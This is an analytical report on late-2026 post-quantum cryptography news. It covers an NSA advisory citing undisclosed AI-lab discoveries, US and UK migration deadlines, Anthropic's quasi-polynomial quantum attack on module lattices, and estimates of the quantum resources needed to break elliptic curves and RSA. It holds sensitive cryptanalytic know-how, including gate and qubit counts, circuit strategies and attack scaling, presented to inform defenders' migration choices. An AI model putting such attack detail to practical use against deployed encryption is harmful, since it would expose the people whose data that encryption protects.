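The NSA tells operators to look particularly for algorithms outside its two approved lists, the Commercial National Security Algorithm suites CNSA 1.0 and CNSA 2.0. CNSA 1.0 covers older public-key methods at approved sizes, and CNSA 2.0 is the post-quantum list. The agency's examples, as Valsorda quotes them, are:

- DSA, an old signature method;
- EdDSA, a newer one that includes the popular Ed25519;
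- deprecated versions of Diffie-Hellman key exchange;
- pairing-based cryptography, which uses elliptic curves with special properties;
- every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, for both key exchange and the ECDSA signature method.

The last item includes P-256 and X25519, which protect much of the web, and the curve used for Bitcoin signatures. The examples do not include RSA. Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Matishak and Martin report that the NSA does not say in the advisory that anyone has broken or weakened these algorithms, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems.

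That last fact weakens the inference considerably. The NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015, and a compliance officer who compared a network with the existing rules would have flagged the same algorithms a year ago. The same officer would have passed RSA at 3,072 bits, because CNSA 1.0 allows it. So the list could have looked like this whether or not the AI companies had found anything about elliptic curves. (Outside national security systems, NIST still approves P-256 and Ed25519, so a civilian agency that uses them today is not breaking a rule.)

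A footnote gives Valsorda better support. In it, the NSA allows that 2,048-bit RSA "may be required for legacy support in certain instances", even though that size falls below the agency's minimum. In the quoted passages it makes no similar allowance for P-256, which by the usual measure is as strong as 3,072-bit RSA and therefore stronger than the 2,048-bit keys. The NSA may have written the footnote because it knew of a new weakness in 256-bit curves, or because it knew how many old certificates are in use. Shachar Hirshberg of the security company Artemis told gHale that 95 percent of the certificates his firm sees across its customers are RSA-2048 and none are post-quantum.

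### RSA as a stopgap

Post-quantum certificates are less widely available than post-quantum key exchange, so as a fallback, the NSA advises operators to check that root certificates use at least 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 when they update their infrastructure.

This is evidence that the NSA knows of no practical attack on 3,072-bit RSA. If it knew of one, it would be leaving military networks open to certificates forged by adversaries with the same knowledge. The same reasoning applies to P-384, so the agency has not given up on elliptic curves altogether.

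The discoveries could still have weakened RSA. A new method that cut the computation needed for factoring a thousandfold would reduce everyone's safety margin, but breaking 3,072-bit keys would remain far out of reach. The NSA could know of such a method and give the same advice. The fallback also offers no protection against quantum computers, so it can only be temporary.

The word "roots" further limits the advice to certificates used only for signing. An operator who signs with RSA for two years and then retires it is safe from an attack that appears in the third year. But an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once an attack exists. Operators who need to protect the contents of their messages should adopt ML-KEM or a hybrid rather than a larger RSA key, which is a poor substitute.

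### The rules already in force

The NSA set no new deadline in its press release. The existing dates come from two sets of rules, one for national security systems and one for civilian agencies.

National security systems follow CNSA 2.0, which the NSA first published in 2022. For general use, it permits only ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, the largest sizes of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto (2026) writes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new acquisitions must "use" quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027, thirty days after the advisory. The NSA's own announcement of October 1 is less strict, requiring only that new commercial systems be "capable of supporting" such algorithms from 2027. Agencies are to phase out by 2030 any older systems that cannot support them. Under the October wording, a router could arrive with ML-KEM installed but switched off, which Otto's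 wording would not allow.

The main rule for civilian agencies is *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 22, 2026. The order is numbered 14409 in the White House's web copy but 14412 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The three agencies also use 14412.

The order's 2030 deadline for agencies covers only key establishment on their most important systems. These are "high value assets" and "high impact systems", roughly the ones whose compromise would do severe damage. The order contains no 2035 date. Two news reports misstate these deadlines. Matishak and Martin write that the order gave agencies until 2035 to finish their migration, while Otto writes that it moved the deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030.

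The later date comes from *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued this memorandum two days after the order, to carry it out.

| Requirement | Deadline | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| NIST completes a trial migration on some of its own systems | December 31, 2027 | Order |
| Agencies support TLS 1.3 or a successor | January 2, 2030 | OMB memorandum, citing an earlier order |
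| Most important systems use PQC for key establishment | December 31, 2030 | Order |
| Covered federal contractors meet NIST standards, including those for PQC | December 31, 2030 | Order, through a procurement rule still to come |
| Most important systems use PQC for signatures | December 31, 2031 | Order |
| Agencies migrate their remaining systems | 2035 | OMB memorandum |

The last date is the most flexible, because Vought tells agencies to consider risk and what suppliers can offer, which leaves room for exceptions. However, the memorandum also extends the 2030 and 2031 dates to systems with highly sensitive data, even if they are not on the order's list. It excludes national security systems, so the memorandum and the NSA advisory apply to different networks.

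Trump issued his order more than five months before the agency statement, and the White House justified it by citing the prospect of large quantum computers, without mentioning AI. Agencies had to submit their migration plans to OMB by October 22, six weeks before the public heard about the discoveries, so they may have planned for the quantum threat alone. This matters most for signatures, which get an extra year on the assumption that forging them requires a quantum computer.

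Officials have until December 19 to propose the contractor rule. By the same date, NIST must revise its program for validating cryptographic products, with the aim of approving them faster. Faster approval could help both agencies and companies, because the NSA tells buyers to prefer validated products, and they cannot buy those until NIST has finished checking them.

### Britain and other allies

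The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued two statements on December 2. In the first, released before the NSA advisory, the centre said the Anthropic papers posed no real threat to ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, told organizations to continue with their existing plans (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

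After the American advisory came out, the NCSC published a second statement with the words "urgent action" in its headline. It still told organizations to follow its existing timelines. When the NCSC announced its roadmap, it gave organizations until 2028 to identify what needs upgrading, until 2031 to complete the highest-priority work and until 2035 to finish everything. KBY Technologies, an IT firm, confirms in its account of the second statement, *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*, that the 2031 deadline did not change.

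Richard Horne, the centre's chief executive, said organizations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology should speed up their migration. In the passage that Otto quotes, he recommended better general security and "a measured approach to PQC migration" for most users and systems. This is sensible for a small firm that still has unpatched servers, because attackers can exploit those without breaking its encryption. The advice for most users is less urgent than the NSA's "immediately accelerate", although both agencies want organizations to use the same algorithms eventually.

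The NCSC cited the American advisory as its reason for the statement, so the statement does not independently confirm the discoveries. Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States make it plausible that the centre's experts have seen more. But the centre kept its dates, which could mean that the experts found the details reassuring or that they had not received them.

On December 3 the NCSC followed up with a blog post, *Cryptographic agility*, warning that cryptography "is developing more quickly than we are used to". Advice to be agile is useful to an organization that does not know which algorithm is in trouble, because agility helps regardless of which one it is.

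Other allies had called for urgency before the December warnings. On September 3, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries issued an appeal to public and private decision-makers, which France's ANSSI describes in *Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* (2026). The agencies wrote of an "imminent quantum threat" and based their case on quantum computers. NIST's stricter timetable for RSA and elliptic curves also predates December. Much of the official pressure to migrate therefore did not come from the AI companies' findings and would remain if those findings proved minor.

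### What official documents can establish

The agencies' two sentences about the undisclosed discoveries give experts nothing to check, unlike Anthropic's lattice papers. The sentences are good evidence that the companies told the government something and that officials took it seriously, because the companies could have contradicted a false account, and eight technology firms endorsed the guidance instead. They are weaker evidence about the mathematics, because the agencies mention consulting the companies that made the discoveries but don't mention any outside reviewer.

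The NSA's instructions for classified American networks deserve more weight than the wording of its warnings. The agency collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so an outsider might distrust its advice to the public. But it has no such motive to weaken classified networks, so its continued reliance on ML-KEM and ML-DSA there is good evidence that its experts trust these algorithms, though they could be wrong.

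The advisory's acceptance of hybrids reveals more than its exclusion of P-256, which is eleven years old and would be in the advisory regardless. Accepting hybrids is a change, and it suggests that the NSA now cares more about speed than it did. It doesn't show why, since the agency could have made the same choice because of a weakness in elliptic curves, a better quantum algorithm or a general fear of what the next models will find.

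Time may not settle the matter either. The agencies could defend their assessment if someone published an attack next month, because it uses the word "current", and also if nobody published one in the next five years, because they never called the threat immediate. To test the claim, outside cryptographers would need at least the name of an affected algorithm and an estimate of the resources required to break it.

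## The published AI results on lattice cryptography

Two days before the agencies issued their warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography that outside experts could check. Anyone can see which mathematical problems the results affect, and cryptographers quickly set a lower bound on the computing resources the attack requires. The attack targets the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards the government wants everyone to adopt, and not RSA or ECC.

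### From draft to publication

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, posted on July 28, 2026, describes how the company's researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme. They also found a new attack on versions of AES that scramble data for fewer rounds than the full cipher. Neither discovery affected any system in production.

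Unreleased Claude models produced the November results, which concern the mathematics of finished standards. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16. The recipients included several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. The panel's existence became public in the last days of November, amid rumors that AI companies had found ways to break widely used encryption.

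The title of the main paper leaked before publication. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who knew of the work, had posted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash cannot be reversed, but anyone can test a guess by hashing it and comparing the results. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono, with the help of two AI models, tried plausible titles until one matched. Anthropic published the papers late on Monday, November 30, and CIRG's assessment is dated the same day.

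Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist, wrote that he didn't understand why Anthropic had not released the paper as soon as the rumors started, since it posed no immediate threat. His own post shows one benefit of waiting for reviewers. He concluded from the title that the structured problems behind the standards "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". After the paper came out, he added a major qualification, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The running time depends on two quantities and grows slowly in only one of them.

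### The structure that the algorithm exploits

In a structured lattice, the degree, n, is the size of each block, and the rank, k, is the number of blocks in the secret. ML-KEM-768 has degree 256 and rank 3, which gives 768 unknowns.

Each list of coefficients in a block represents a polynomial. In a block of size 4, the list (a, b, c, d) stands for a + bx + cx² + dx³, with the rule that x⁴ equals −1. Multiplying by x gives ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴, and the rule turns the last term into −d. The result is the list (−d, a, b, c). The same shift and sign change generate one ML-KEM equation from another. Mathematicians call this number system a power-of-two cyclotomic ring, and a lattice built from k such blocks is a module lattice.

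This arithmetic gives the lattice a symmetry. If a one-block lattice of this kind contains the point (3, 1, 0, 2), it also contains (−2, 3, 1, 0), which is the same distance from the origin. Anyone who finds one short vector in a lattice with blocks of size 256 therefore gets 255 more without further searching. An unstructured lattice is closed under addition and subtraction, but shifting a point's coordinates usually gives a point outside the lattice.

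The symmetry is limited when there are several blocks, because multiplying by x shifts them all at once and gives no information about how one block relates to another. With k = 1, the whole secret is a single block and the structure is strongest. When every block holds just one number, the shift does nothing useful and the lattice is unstructured. ML-KEM lies between these extremes, with a few large blocks.

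CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) attributes the new algorithm's advantage to this kind of algebraic structure. On a quantum computer, the algorithm solves certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of the learning-with-errors problem that underlies the standards. Apart from factors polynomial in the input size, its running time is n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank k, such as k² or k³.

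### What "quasi-polynomial" means

Since n equals 2^(log₂ n), the running time is roughly 2^(poly(k) × (log₂ n)²). For a fixed rank, the exponent grows with the square of the logarithm of n, much more slowly than n does. The running time is therefore quasi-polynomial, which for large enough n is slower than any polynomial time but much faster than exponential time.

Suppose a polynomial algorithm takes n³ steps, a quasi-polynomial one takes n^(log₂ n) and an exponential one takes 2ⁿ. At n = 256, they take 2²⁴, 2⁶⁴ and 2²⁵⁶ steps. At n = 512, they take 2²⁷, 2⁸¹ and 2⁵¹². Doubling n therefore multiplies the number of steps by 8 for the polynomial algorithm, by about 131,000 for the quasi-polynomial one, and by 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number, for the exponential one.

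Cryptographers care about this because they usually respond to a better attack by making keys larger. Modestly larger keys restore the safety margin if the best attack takes exponential time, but they add far less security if it takes quasi-polynomial time. CIRG makes this point in its summary, writing that scaling up the standards "in a certain way" would increase their quantum security much more slowly than experts had believed.

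### Why ML-KEM and ML-DSA escape

That "certain way" is to increase n. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks. The number of blocks, called the rank k, is 2, 3 or 4 in ML-KEM. The new algorithm handles larger n well but larger k badly, so it scales poorly to the standards' higher security levels.

An algorithm can be better in theory and useless in practice. Suppose, for example, that a new method takes 2^(20 (log₂ n)²) steps and an older one takes 2^(n/2). The constants 20 and 1/2 are invented and are not estimates of any real attack.

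| Block size n | New method | Older method | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸⁰ | 2¹²⁸ | Older |
| 4,096 | 2²⁸⁸⁰ | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | Older |
| 8,192 | 2³³⁸⁰ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | New |
| 65,536 | 2⁵¹²⁰ | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | New |

The new method becomes faster than the older one at a block size of about 6,400, but at that size it would still take more than 2³⁰⁰⁰ steps, so nobody could run it. Between the last two rows, the block size grows eightfold, which multiplies the older method's exponent by eight but raises the new method's by only about 50%.

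The same invented example can include the rank, k, by making the new method's exponent 5k²(log₂ n)² and the older method's nk/4. These formulas reproduce the table when k is 2. With n fixed at 256, moving from two blocks to four raises the older method's exponent from 128 to 256 and the new method's from 1280 to 5120. Under these assumptions, the larger key makes the new attack slower than the old one by an even wider margin.

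CIRG has estimated how many quantum operations the attack would need against the smallest parameter sets, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. Its members used AI models to help optimize the attack and then made assumptions that favored the attacker. They still found that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits.

Blind guessing would take less computation than the attack. The secret in ML-KEM-512 consists of 512 numbers between −3 and 3, so there are 7⁵¹², or about 2¹⁴³⁷, possibilities. A quantum computer can search a list in roughly the square root of its length, or about 2⁷¹⁹ steps here. That search is itself infeasible, and much better attacks exist, though they are also far out of reach. According to Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* (2026), the paper calls its method "galactic", the usual term for an algorithm that is faster than the alternatives only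 on inputs too large to occur in practice. An MIT cryptographer said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), which if anything understates the difficulty.

The forthcoming signature standard FN-DSA is more exposed in that it gains security by increasing its block size, n, from 512 at the lower security level to 1,024 at the higher one. Both sizes are still far too small for the attack to be useful, but if the attack improves, a designer couldn't make FN-DSA much stronger simply by increasing n further. Ryan, writing for Trail of Bits, includes FN-DSA among the schemes whose key strengths cryptographers should reassess.

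### How the attack might improve

CIRG considers it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, but leaves open whether they will make the standards easier to break. Aaronson warned in the original post that an algorithm's constants "can be and very often are improved". That is generally true, but in a formula like this one the important constant is in the exponent. In the invented example, a programmer who made the new method a thousand times faster would reduce 2¹²⁸⁰ to about 2¹²⁷⁰. To match the older method at n = 256, researchers would have to cut the factor of 20 to 2, a speed-up of 2¹¹⁵². Better engineering of the existing algorithm would not achieve this, so they would need new mathematics.

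New mathematics is possible, and the running time's dependence on rank is an obvious place to look for it. Aaronson later commented that the effect on real encryption depends strongly on whether anyone can improve that part of the running time. If the exponent grew in proportion to k rather than to a higher power of k, every security level of ML-KEM would get less protection from its extra blocks.

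According to Otto's report, Anthropic tried to turn the method into a practical threat and could not. The company still calls ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of "the strongest public key algorithms available", but says its long-term confidence in them has fallen somewhat. The failed attempt is useful evidence of what Anthropic's models could do in November 2026, but weaker evidence of what will be possible in 2030, because the company's models went from weakening a proposed signature scheme to finding this algorithm in about four months.

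### Better news for unstructured lattices

The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. According to CIRG, some of Anthropic's findings strengthen the theoretical foundation of these systems. In this field, that usually means proofs that anyone who could break randomly generated keys could also solve the hardest cases of a well-studied lattice problem. CIRG also notes that Anthropic searched for better attacks and found no better quantum attacks on unstructured systems and no better classical attacks on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured.

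CIRG calls this "meaningful evidence" for the post-quantum security of unstructured lattices. A failed search is stronger evidence if the model spent months trying many approaches than if it spent an afternoon, so CIRG wants AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.

Giving up structure makes keys and messages larger. FrodoKEM, a well-known scheme based on unstructured lattices, has a public key of 15,632 bytes at its middle security level, compared with 1,184 for ML-KEM-768. Including the reply, key establishment would take about 31 kilobytes per connection instead of 2.3. This hardly matters for a file transfer, but a busy website makes millions of short connections. The new algorithm makes it harder to dismiss a question Aaronson asked designers years earlier, which was why they would not accept larger keys in exchange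 for a problem "less likely to admit some clever algorithm". He never got an answer that seemed fully convincing.

AI has also contributed to research on unstructured lattices. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) presents an algorithm for a problem that, in suitable versions, is equivalent to ordinary learning with errors, the basis of unstructured schemes. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found the algorithm's main idea in July in conversation with the paper's human author, who then verified and simplified it.

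In a dihedral coset problem, a quantum computer receives a supply of states that each combine two values, x and x + s, where s is the secret and x is chosen at random for each state. Measuring a state directly gives only one random-looking value. The computer instead combines states in pairs, keeps the useful results and repeats until they reveal part of s. Every round uses up states, so the method needs a large supply.

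That requirement protects ordinary learning with errors for now. The known conversions from encryption problems yield only a polynomial number of sufficiently clean states, but the new algorithm needs a quasi-polynomial number. As a rough illustration, when n = 512, n² is about 262,000, while n^(log₂ n) is 2⁸¹. The author writes that an algorithm that works with fewer states or a conversion that supplies more could close the gap. Either would be a serious problem for the systems that look safest after Anthropic's papers.

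### The classical attacks

CIRG mentions in a footnote that researchers have recently found classical attacks on structured lattices, separate from Anthropic's work, that run in slightly less than exponential time. The attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about a type of logic puzzle. The puzzle has n switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions, each involving three switches. The conjecture was that every method of solving it takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero.

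Any problem whose answers are easy to check can be rewritten as a list of such conditions, so a faster way of solving the puzzles is also a faster attack on encryption, unless the rewriting adds so many switches that it cancels the gain. CIRG describes the resulting attacks as only "slightly" subexponential, and still judges every known attack on the standards to be far beyond practical reach.

In September, another classical result, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026), gave an algorithm for unstructured learning with errors whose running time is 2 raised to a multiple of n/ln ln n, where ln ln n is the natural logarithm taken twice. Because ln ln n is about 1.8 when n is 512 and only 2.6 when n is a million, the exponent grows almost in proportion to n, and the running time is only slightly subexponential. The multiple is unspecified, so the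 formula can't be used to calculate how long breaking a particular key would take.

Hu's algorithm works when the errors are very small and the modulus is of ordinary size, or when the errors are larger but the modulus is much larger. Hu notes that the analysis does not directly apply to ML-KEM, because the analysis assumes that the coefficients are independent and ML-KEM's are not. The structure that Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits makes a classical proof harder here. The lack of a proof does not protect ML-KEM, because an attack can work without one.

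### What the experts advise

CIRG recommends that organizations continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, but choose the highest security level each application can support. For key establishment, this would often mean ML-KEM-1024, whose public key is 384 bytes larger than ML-KEM-768's. CIRG also recommends hybrids and agile designs, and urges NIST to give high priority to standardizing methods based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

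Ryan advises organizations that already use ML-KEM, ML-DSA or FN-DSA to "do nothing" for now. The new results do not put their data at additional risk, and engineers who rush to replace keys or settings could make a mistake that does. Ryan suggests that organizations still planning a deployment watch for guidance from experts and standards bodies, which Ryan expects to take weeks or months.

A company that already runs ML-KEM-768 can follow both CIRG's advice and Ryan's, since CIRG addresses its point about security levels to new adopters. The two differ more for a company about to start. CIRG tells it to proceed and choose a high security level, while Ryan puts more weight on NIST's eventual guidance. A reasonable course would be to start on the parts that won't change, such as the inventory and the upgrade to TLS 1.3, and to choose ML-KEM-1024 for new systems wherever it fits.

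Earlier in 2026, before the papers came out, Cloudflare added hybrid ML-KEM to its IPsec service, which encrypts traffic between networks, to defend against "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. When it announced the change, the company described ML-KEM's mathematical assumptions as "not known to be vulnerable to attacks by quantum computers". That description now needs a qualification, because a quantum algorithm weakens the assumptions when the blocks are very large, though not at the size ML-KEM uses.

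The usual hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, includes an elliptic curve that would still protect traffic from a classical attack on lattices. But a quantum computer able to run an improved version of Anthropic's attack could almost certainly run Shor's algorithm too, and would break both halves. Protecting against that requires two post-quantum methods with different foundations, such as ML-KEM and the code-based HQC. CIRG asks for schemes "based on different mathematical foundations", a description that fits both combinations.

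### Whether to adopt standards under new study

CIRG argues that organizations should still make the years-long move to the new standard, even though its foundations have recently become less certain, because delay would prolong the use of systems that a quantum computer can break with far fewer resources. As a rough guide, the work in Shor's algorithm grows with the cube of the key length. For a 2,048-bit key, that is about 2³³, compared with more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for ML-KEM-512.

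The choice is even easier for key establishment, because a hybrid lets an organization add ML-KEM and keep its elliptic curve. Aaronson sees no imminent danger, partly because these lattice systems are apparently not used in isolation. His other two reasons are the huge constants and the need for a quantum computer.

Signatures are a harder case because many organizations will replace RSA with ML-DSA alone, and they would depend completely on lattices once they stop accepting RSA. For a device whose signature check is fixed at the factory, the hash-based SLH-DSA is the safer choice if the device can handle its larger signatures.

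The best argument for waiting is the cost of migrating twice. A hospital that finishes moving to ML-KEM in 2030 and has to replace it in 2033 will have paid for much of the work twice. But much of a first migration is finding where cryptography is used, replacing equipment that can't be updated, and making algorithms easier to swap. None of this depends on lattices, and it would make the second migration cheaper. Waiting for a better algorithm also has no clear end, since any successor would need its own years of study and would face attacks by AI models from the start.

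This reasoning would fail if someone found a practical classical attack on ML-KEM while RSA and elliptic curves remained secure. Users of a hybrid would still be protected, but users of ML-KEM alone would have been better off not switching. Nothing in the published results suggests this will happen, but the possibility is a reason to prefer hybrids during the transition over moving to ML-KEM alone as quickly as possible.

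### Could these be the discoveries the agencies meant?

*Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the lattice results pose no practical threat "today" but that large technology companies have joined the NSA in urging a fast migration. Because the lattice papers and the government's warning came out close together, a reader could easily assume that the results prompted the calls to migrate.

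Parts of the agency statement do fit Anthropic's findings. Anthropic is an American company, and it gave the findings to the government 16 days before the warning, long enough for officials to consult experts and draft guidance. ML-KEM is in current use, and a galactic attack poses no immediate and widespread threat to it. The agencies referred to several companies, but that doesn't rule out this reading. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also led to attacks on structured lattices, so officials could have counted it as a second company's discovery.

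The instructions fit a concern about lattice attacks much worse, as the NSA's continued reliance on lattices suggests. If such attacks were the main concern, one would expect officials to recommend hybrids more strongly, speed up HQC or tell operators to prefer hash-based signatures. The NSA's phrase "significant threat" is also hard to apply to an attack that takes more computation than guessing the key. CIRG and Ryan, who both wrote before the warning and knew the lattice results well, saw no emergency in them.

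After an AI model found an unexpected weakness in a problem that specialists had studied for years, officials might reasonably have worried about what the next model would find in factoring or elliptic curves. That would explain a general call for haste and crypto-agility, but not why the agencies wrote that the discoveries already affect the security of cryptography in use. The lattice papers may be among the disclosures, but they cannot be the whole reason for the government's advice.

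## Estimates of the quantum computer needed to break RSA and elliptic curves

The quantum argument for abandoning RSA and elliptic curves was public months before the December warning, and anyone can check most of it. In March 2026, two teams published estimates that a much smaller quantum computer could break 256-bit elliptic curves than earlier work had suggested. Nobody has built such a machine, but other researchers have since matched and improved on the attack behind both estimates.

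### From an algorithm to a machine

An estimate starts with a count of operations on perfect hardware. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gives such a count for secp256k1, the curve used for Bitcoin signatures.

Shor's algorithm has to compute uP + vQ, where P is a fixed point on the curve, Q is the victim's public key, and u and v are 256-bit numbers in superposition. The circuit handles the 512 bits 16 at a time, looking up the right multiple in a table of 65,536 precomputed points, so it needs 32 additions instead of the 512 it would take to handle the bits one by one. A lookup can replace the first addition, and extra work on an ordinary computer can replace the last three, which leaves 28.

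Each addition takes about 1.9 million Toffoli gates, plus about 200,000 for the lookups, so the whole attack takes about 58 million. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. It uses a lot of resources on an error-corrected machine, so researchers measure the size of an attack by counting these gates. The opening of Ivezic's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) gives the gate count for a single addition as the total for the whole attack, which makes the attack look 28 times easier than it is. The circuit also needs 1,462 logical qubits, which are qubits that almost never fail.

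Researchers commonly assume that physical qubits make one error in every thousand operations. With 1,462 logical qubits and 58 million steps, the attack has about 84 billion opportunities for a logical error, and a single error can spoil the result. Error correction protects against this by spreading each logical qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly measures groups of physical qubits in a way that reveals errors but not the data, and an ordinary computer works out the corrections. The number of physical qubits needed depends on how often they fail, how they are connected and how long the computation lasts.

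### Google's hidden circuits

A 2026 paper led by Google Quantum AI, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues), describes two versions of the attack on secp256k1. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Daniel Litinski's 2023 method needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many logical qubits as these versions. Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher had reduced the number of logical qubits to about 1,100 in *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (2026), but their method takes more than 100 billion gates.

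The Google team assumed a superconducting chip similar to the company's existing ones but larger, with each qubit connected to four neighbors and one error per thousand operations. On that hardware, either version would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, or roughly 350 to 400 for each logical qubit. The team also assumed that the control electronics take 10 microseconds to react to a measurement and that each gate takes 15 microseconds. At that speed, the two versions would take about 18 and 23 minutes.

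Half of the computation depends only on the curve, so an attacker can do it in advance. The rest takes 9 or 12 minutes once a public key appears. Bitcoin records a new block about every ten minutes, so a thief could sometimes forge a payment before the network recorded the real one. Babbush and colleagues estimate that this would succeed just under 41 percent of the time in idealized conditions. An attacker whose machine took days could steal only coins whose public keys had long been visible.

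These figures don't apply directly to P-256. The arithmetic for secp256k1 takes unusually few gates because its prime is very close to a power of two. Schrottenloher's circuit for an arbitrary 256-bit prime takes about 84 million gates instead of 58 million, which at Google's assumed speed would add about seven minutes.

Google did not publish its circuits. According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, it consulted the US government and released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without seeing the details behind it. A program ran the secret circuit on about 9,000 random additions, checked the answers and counted the qubits and gates. The proof shows that the program ran and the circuit passed, and it covers the qubit and gate counts for one addition. It does not cover the figure of 500,000 physical qubits,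 which depends on the hardware assumptions.

In April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described how bugs in Google's checking program had let Trail of Bits produce a valid proof for a circuit with supposedly no Toffoli gates. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. In June, Schrottenloher provided better confirmation of those claims by publishing open circuits with about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 percent fewer gates.

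Gidney, who designed the original improvement at Google, explained in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that its key idea was already in one of the team's earlier papers. He also thought that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem and assures them that it can be solved. He concluded, "We should just publish openly." The secret had lasted two months, which suggests that the AI companies' discoveries may be hard to keep quiet until the migration is over.

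*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents competed to reduce the qubits and gates needed for the point addition. By July 26 they had reduced the product of the two to less than half of Google's figure. The comparison is inexact, because the contest supplies one of the two points as ordinary data, while the real attack needs it in superposition. A version adapted to the real attack still used fewer qubits and fewer gates than either of Google's circuits.

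### Oratomic's 10,000 atoms

On the same day as Google's paper, the company Oratomic released an estimate that called for far fewer qubits. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed a computer that holds single atoms in place with lasers and moves them during the computation. Because the machine can bring distant atoms together, it can use denser error-correcting codes than a flat chip that connects only neighboring qubits. Its memory needs only three or four physical qubits per logical qubit. The smallest design has 9,739 physical qubits in total.

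The low qubit count makes the attack slower. The team assumed that each round of error correction takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than on a superconducting chip. With 11,961 qubits, a Toffoli gate would take about a quarter of a second and the attack about 264 days. By the paper's formulas, the 9,739-qubit design would take about 900 days. The abstract gives "just a few days" for a system of 26,000 qubits, but the fastest time in the body of the paper is 10 days. That version runs many gates in parallel, using a technique that researchers have simulated for only about ten operations at once.

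The abstract refers to P-256, but the running times use Google's gate counts for secp256k1. With Schrottenloher's gate count for an arbitrary prime, the 11,961-qubit machine would take about 310 days.

Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but without computing on them. They have run error-corrected operations on about 500 atoms, and each round took several milliseconds. Cain and colleagues think these advances are compatible, but nobody has combined them in one machine. The error rates for the largest codes are extrapolated from simulations.

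### Later estimates

The next estimate came from IonQ, which builds computers from electrically trapped ions. In *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026) reduced the attack on secp256k1 to about 39 million Toffoli gates and mapped it onto 19,397 physical qubits. Each attempt would take 25.7 days and might fail. Quantum Computing Report gives a likely success rate of 63.3 percent, while a later paper gives 86.1 percent for the same design, perhaps from a revised version. Finding a key would take about 41 days on average at the first rate and 30 at the second.

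That later paper, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack split into 102 shorter runs. The largest is 3.87 times smaller than IonQ's single run, so the attack could tolerate each logical qubit failing almost four times as often, but the attacker does nearly nine times as much total work as in three IonQ runs.

In October, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that 22,593 cat qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA key in 3.14 days, and that fewer than 30,000 could break the elliptic curve secp256k1 in about an hour. Their company, Alice & Bob, is developing these qubits, which are superconducting circuits designed to make bit flips extremely rare. A quantum computer has to correct both bit flips and phase flips. When bit flips are rare, error correction can concentrate on phase flips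 and needs fewer qubits.

The RSA estimate assumes a qubit can go about 100 years between bit flips, which the team acknowledges is far longer than any interval measured so far. If a qubit flipped about once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

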